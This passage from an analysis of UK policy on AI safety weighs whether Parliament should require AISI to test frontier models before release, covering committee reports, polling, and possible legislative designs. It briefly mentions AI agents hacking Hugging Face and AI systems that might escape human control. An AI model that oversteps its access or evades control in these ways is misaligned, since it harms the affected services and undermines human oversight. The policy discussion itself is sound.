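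A common rule would deal with most of Reynolds's objections. A developer would gain nothing by leaving Britain out if it faced the same test in every large market, and Washington could hardly call a rule discriminatory after agreeing to it. But getting Washington to agree would be difficult. A few hours before Burnham spoke, Donald Trump told the same assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that America would "encourage it, not rein it in".

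Washington may be more willing to accept voluntary principles. In October the White House and some of the leading developers published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes it as a voluntary move towards self-regulation and calls it largely a positive step. A Manchester Compact along these lines might attract more signatures, but it would not give AISI the right to conduct tests.

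Burnham compared his plan to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles through the G20 and then put them into effect at home. If Britain follows that model, it will still eventually need domestic rules. Preparing them now would shorten the wait and give British negotiators a working example to show other countries.

Britain has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI but has not ratified it (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

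### The case for a law

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as Britain already does for foreign cars and medicines. A manufacturer that dislikes the rules can choose not to sell there, and the government fears that AI developers would do the same. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers would accept a testing duty rather than give up their British customers.

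Byrne's committee has eleven members, seven of them Labour. Its report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November and lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Four of them bear directly on testing:

- AISI has no legal power to obtain a model
- nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently
- developers need not produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it
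- the government cannot restrict or halt a release

The committee values what AISI has achieved through cooperation and wants to protect it. But it says voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Reynolds mostly discusses access and does not address such disagreements, in which the company now makes the final decision.

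The committee also argues for safety rules on economic grounds, citing OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and arguing that this gain depends on people trusting the technology. Narayan made a similar point to MPs in February, saying that people too often thought of adoption and safety as a trade-off, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The OECD estimates cover AI's possible effect on productivity, but do not show how much of the gain would depend on a testing law.

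Reynolds could quote back to Byrne the report's statement that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond "the UK's jurisdictional reach". That fairly describes where they train their models, but Parliament can still regulate what they sell in Britain.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, would go further and require prior approval for AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says that the law mostly puts responsibility on the organisations that use AI, and that regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it. The committee would ban the most powerful systems if they risked very serious harm, for example by escaping human control. It also wants an independent statutory regulator, which would set out the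 details in codes of practice that it could update faster than Parliament can amend an act.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says its proposals need not stop AI from contributing to economic growth where that can be done safely. But requiring prior approval for AI that poses a "high risk to human rights" is a form of licensing, and it could cover recruitment tools as well as frontier models. It would affect many more companies than a testing duty would, so the government's warnings about access and delay apply more strongly to it.

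In a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. She has not proposed a design for compulsory testing. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, which she called "a clear conflict of interest". She did not connect this to testing, but outsiders have more reason to want a legal duty to test when people move between government and the developers.

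MPs have known for years that voluntary access can fail. In 2024 the technology committee reported that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, and it asked the next government to name any developer that refused (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*).

Some campaigners and parliamentarians want much more than testing. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Reynolds treated a ban and testing together when he warned against laws to slow or regulate frontier AI. But ministers can reject a ban without rejecting a test, and a three-week test with a deadline would barely slow developers down.

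Support for compulsory testing also came from Microsoft, whose £22 billion pledge was the largest in the £31 billion technology package of September 2025. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, says that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release and that "it is time to make that testing mandatory". Microsoft was not writing about Britain in particular, and it wants countries to align their tests. It also sells other developers' models alongside its own, so some of the burden would fall on its suppliers. Still, because one of the biggest American investors is asking for compulsory testing, it is hard to argue that the requirement would in itself drive such investors away.

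### Public opinion

Polls suggest that a testing law would be popular. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*, from September 2025, reports these figures from YouGov:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Audits of powerful AI systems | 96% |
| A power to shut down unsafe AI | 95% |
| Approval before a company trains a frontier model | 90% |
| A UK AI regulator | Nearly 80% |
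| Legal powers for AISI | About 75% |

City AM does not give the wording of the questions or say who paid for the polling. This matters because campaign groups often commission polls on AI, and asking about "unsafe" AI encourages people to say yes. It is also odd that more people wanted audits than wanted a regulator, since somebody would have to carry out or enforce the audits. The questions may have come from different surveys, or the higher figures may leave out people who answered "don't know".

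None of the questions was about testing before release. The closest was about approval before training, which is stricter. The figures are probably right about the general direction of opinion, which agrees with the March 2025 survey on stopping risky AI products. But they do not show whether people would still want a law if it meant getting new models later than Americans do, and they are too vague to settle an argument about what Britain should be willing to give up.

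### Four predictions in the government's case

The government's case combines several predictions, and some have more support than others.

1. Developers would keep models out of Britain. Under data protection law, four American developers delayed or withheld about 7% of their releases in Britain but never the top-ranked model, so occasional delays are more likely than a lasting loss of access.
2. Washington would end AISI's early access. The White House interrupted that access when Britain had no frontier AI law, and let it resume while ministers were openly considering new legal powers, so the absence of a law was no protection.
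3. A statute would soon be out of date. The EU's AI Act combines a fixed computing threshold with a power to designate other models, which shows that legislators can reduce this problem.
4. No single country can govern models built abroad. The EU's rules already apply to American developers, and the government's own AI clause in the cybersecurity bill would apply to foreign ones, though no rule on supply could cover a model that its developer does not offer in Britain.

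The fourth prediction is also hard to reconcile with the first. If Britain had nobody to regulate, a testing law would be pointless, but the country could hardly lose access to models because of it. The warning about access assumes that developers sell to Britain and would notice the law. Reynolds could reply that the British market is big enough for the law to annoy developers but too small to change what they do. That position is coherent, but it depends on the size of the market relative to the burden of the duty, and the burden looks small for a short test that developers mostly accept already.

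The second prediction is the hardest to dismiss, because good drafting can reduce delays and keep a law up to date, but Parliament cannot control how an American president reacts. The evidence shows that Washington can cut AISI off even if Britain passes no law, but passing one could still raise the risk.

### Designs between a promise and a ban

Britain could legislate without imposing a blanket ban on untested models. Several designs would answer at least one of the government's objections, though each involves a trade-off.

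The mildest option is for the UK to copy California's disclosure duties and accept the same documents. This would address the concern about access but would not give AISI a right to test models.

That could change if American states start to require testing. Illinois already requires outside evaluation. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). These are only proposals, and ambitious AI bills have failed or been weakened in California's legislature before. If they became law, though, a developer would find it hard to refuse Britain a test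 that it had to pass at home.

Britain could also accept American test results. A developer would meet its British duty if CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, had tested the model and AISI had received the full results. This would suit Washington's wish to go first and would avoid testing everything twice. But Britain would depend on another government's judgement, and on a body with much less money than AISI. American testing is also voluntary, so some models might have no American results, in which case the law could require AISI to test them itself. The law could also reserve a few days for AISI's own checks, which would be useful because AISI has found problems that did not appear in a developer's published results.

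Another option is to give AISI a legal footing but no power over companies. An act could set out its purpose, protect its independence and funding, and specify when it must publish its findings. A separate regulator could handle any penalties. British air accident investigators work in roughly this way, establishing causes to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame. This addresses the officials' fear, because developers could keep sharing details with AISI without handing evidence to the body that might fine them. It would work only if the law strictly limited what AISI could pass on. Even then, developers might not trust those limits, and AISI would have no way to compel a developer that stopped cooperating.

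Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" between staying close to the developers and answering louder calls for regulation. A testing duty would also add to its work. AISI can now choose which models to examine, but under a duty it would have to test every model the law covered, on time. Metreweli put its funding at £80 million a year, against worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion. A testing law without more money for testers would create the delays that ministers say they want to avoid.

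The last design is a testing duty that Parliament would pass now but that would take effect only if developers stopped sharing their models voluntarily. A partial precedent is the Conservatives' policy of legislating only if voluntary measures fell short, quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. That policy was not law, so the next government was free to ignore it. A power already in law would be quicker to use and a more credible threat.

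It would also answer the complaint that Britain would be risking its access for nothing, since a developer that cooperates would notice no difference. But failure is hard to define. If the duty began whenever a developer released a frontier model in Britain without giving AISI 21 days with it, Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 would probably have triggered it, because Anthropic reportedly did not submit the model. Yet Anthropic seems to have been following a request from the White House, so the duty would have started in the middle of a dispute between the two governments, while Narayan was trying to resolve it quietly.

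Ministers could avoid this if they could choose when the duty started. But they might then never start it, since a minister who fears losing access in December 2026 will probably still fear it after a developer has withheld a model. As a compromise, the duty could start automatically after, say, 90 days without access, unless the Commons voted to postpone it. The disruption in September and October, which lasted roughly six weeks, would have been too short to trigger it.

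All of these designs work less well for open-weight models. Metreweli wanted testing to cover them too, and the business committee asked for stronger safeguards because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A Chinese developer with no staff or customers in Britain could ignore a testing duty and publish its model online. AISI could test the model only after its release, by downloading it like anyone else. Britain could warn people about the model, stop public bodies from using it and bar British cloud companies from hosting it.
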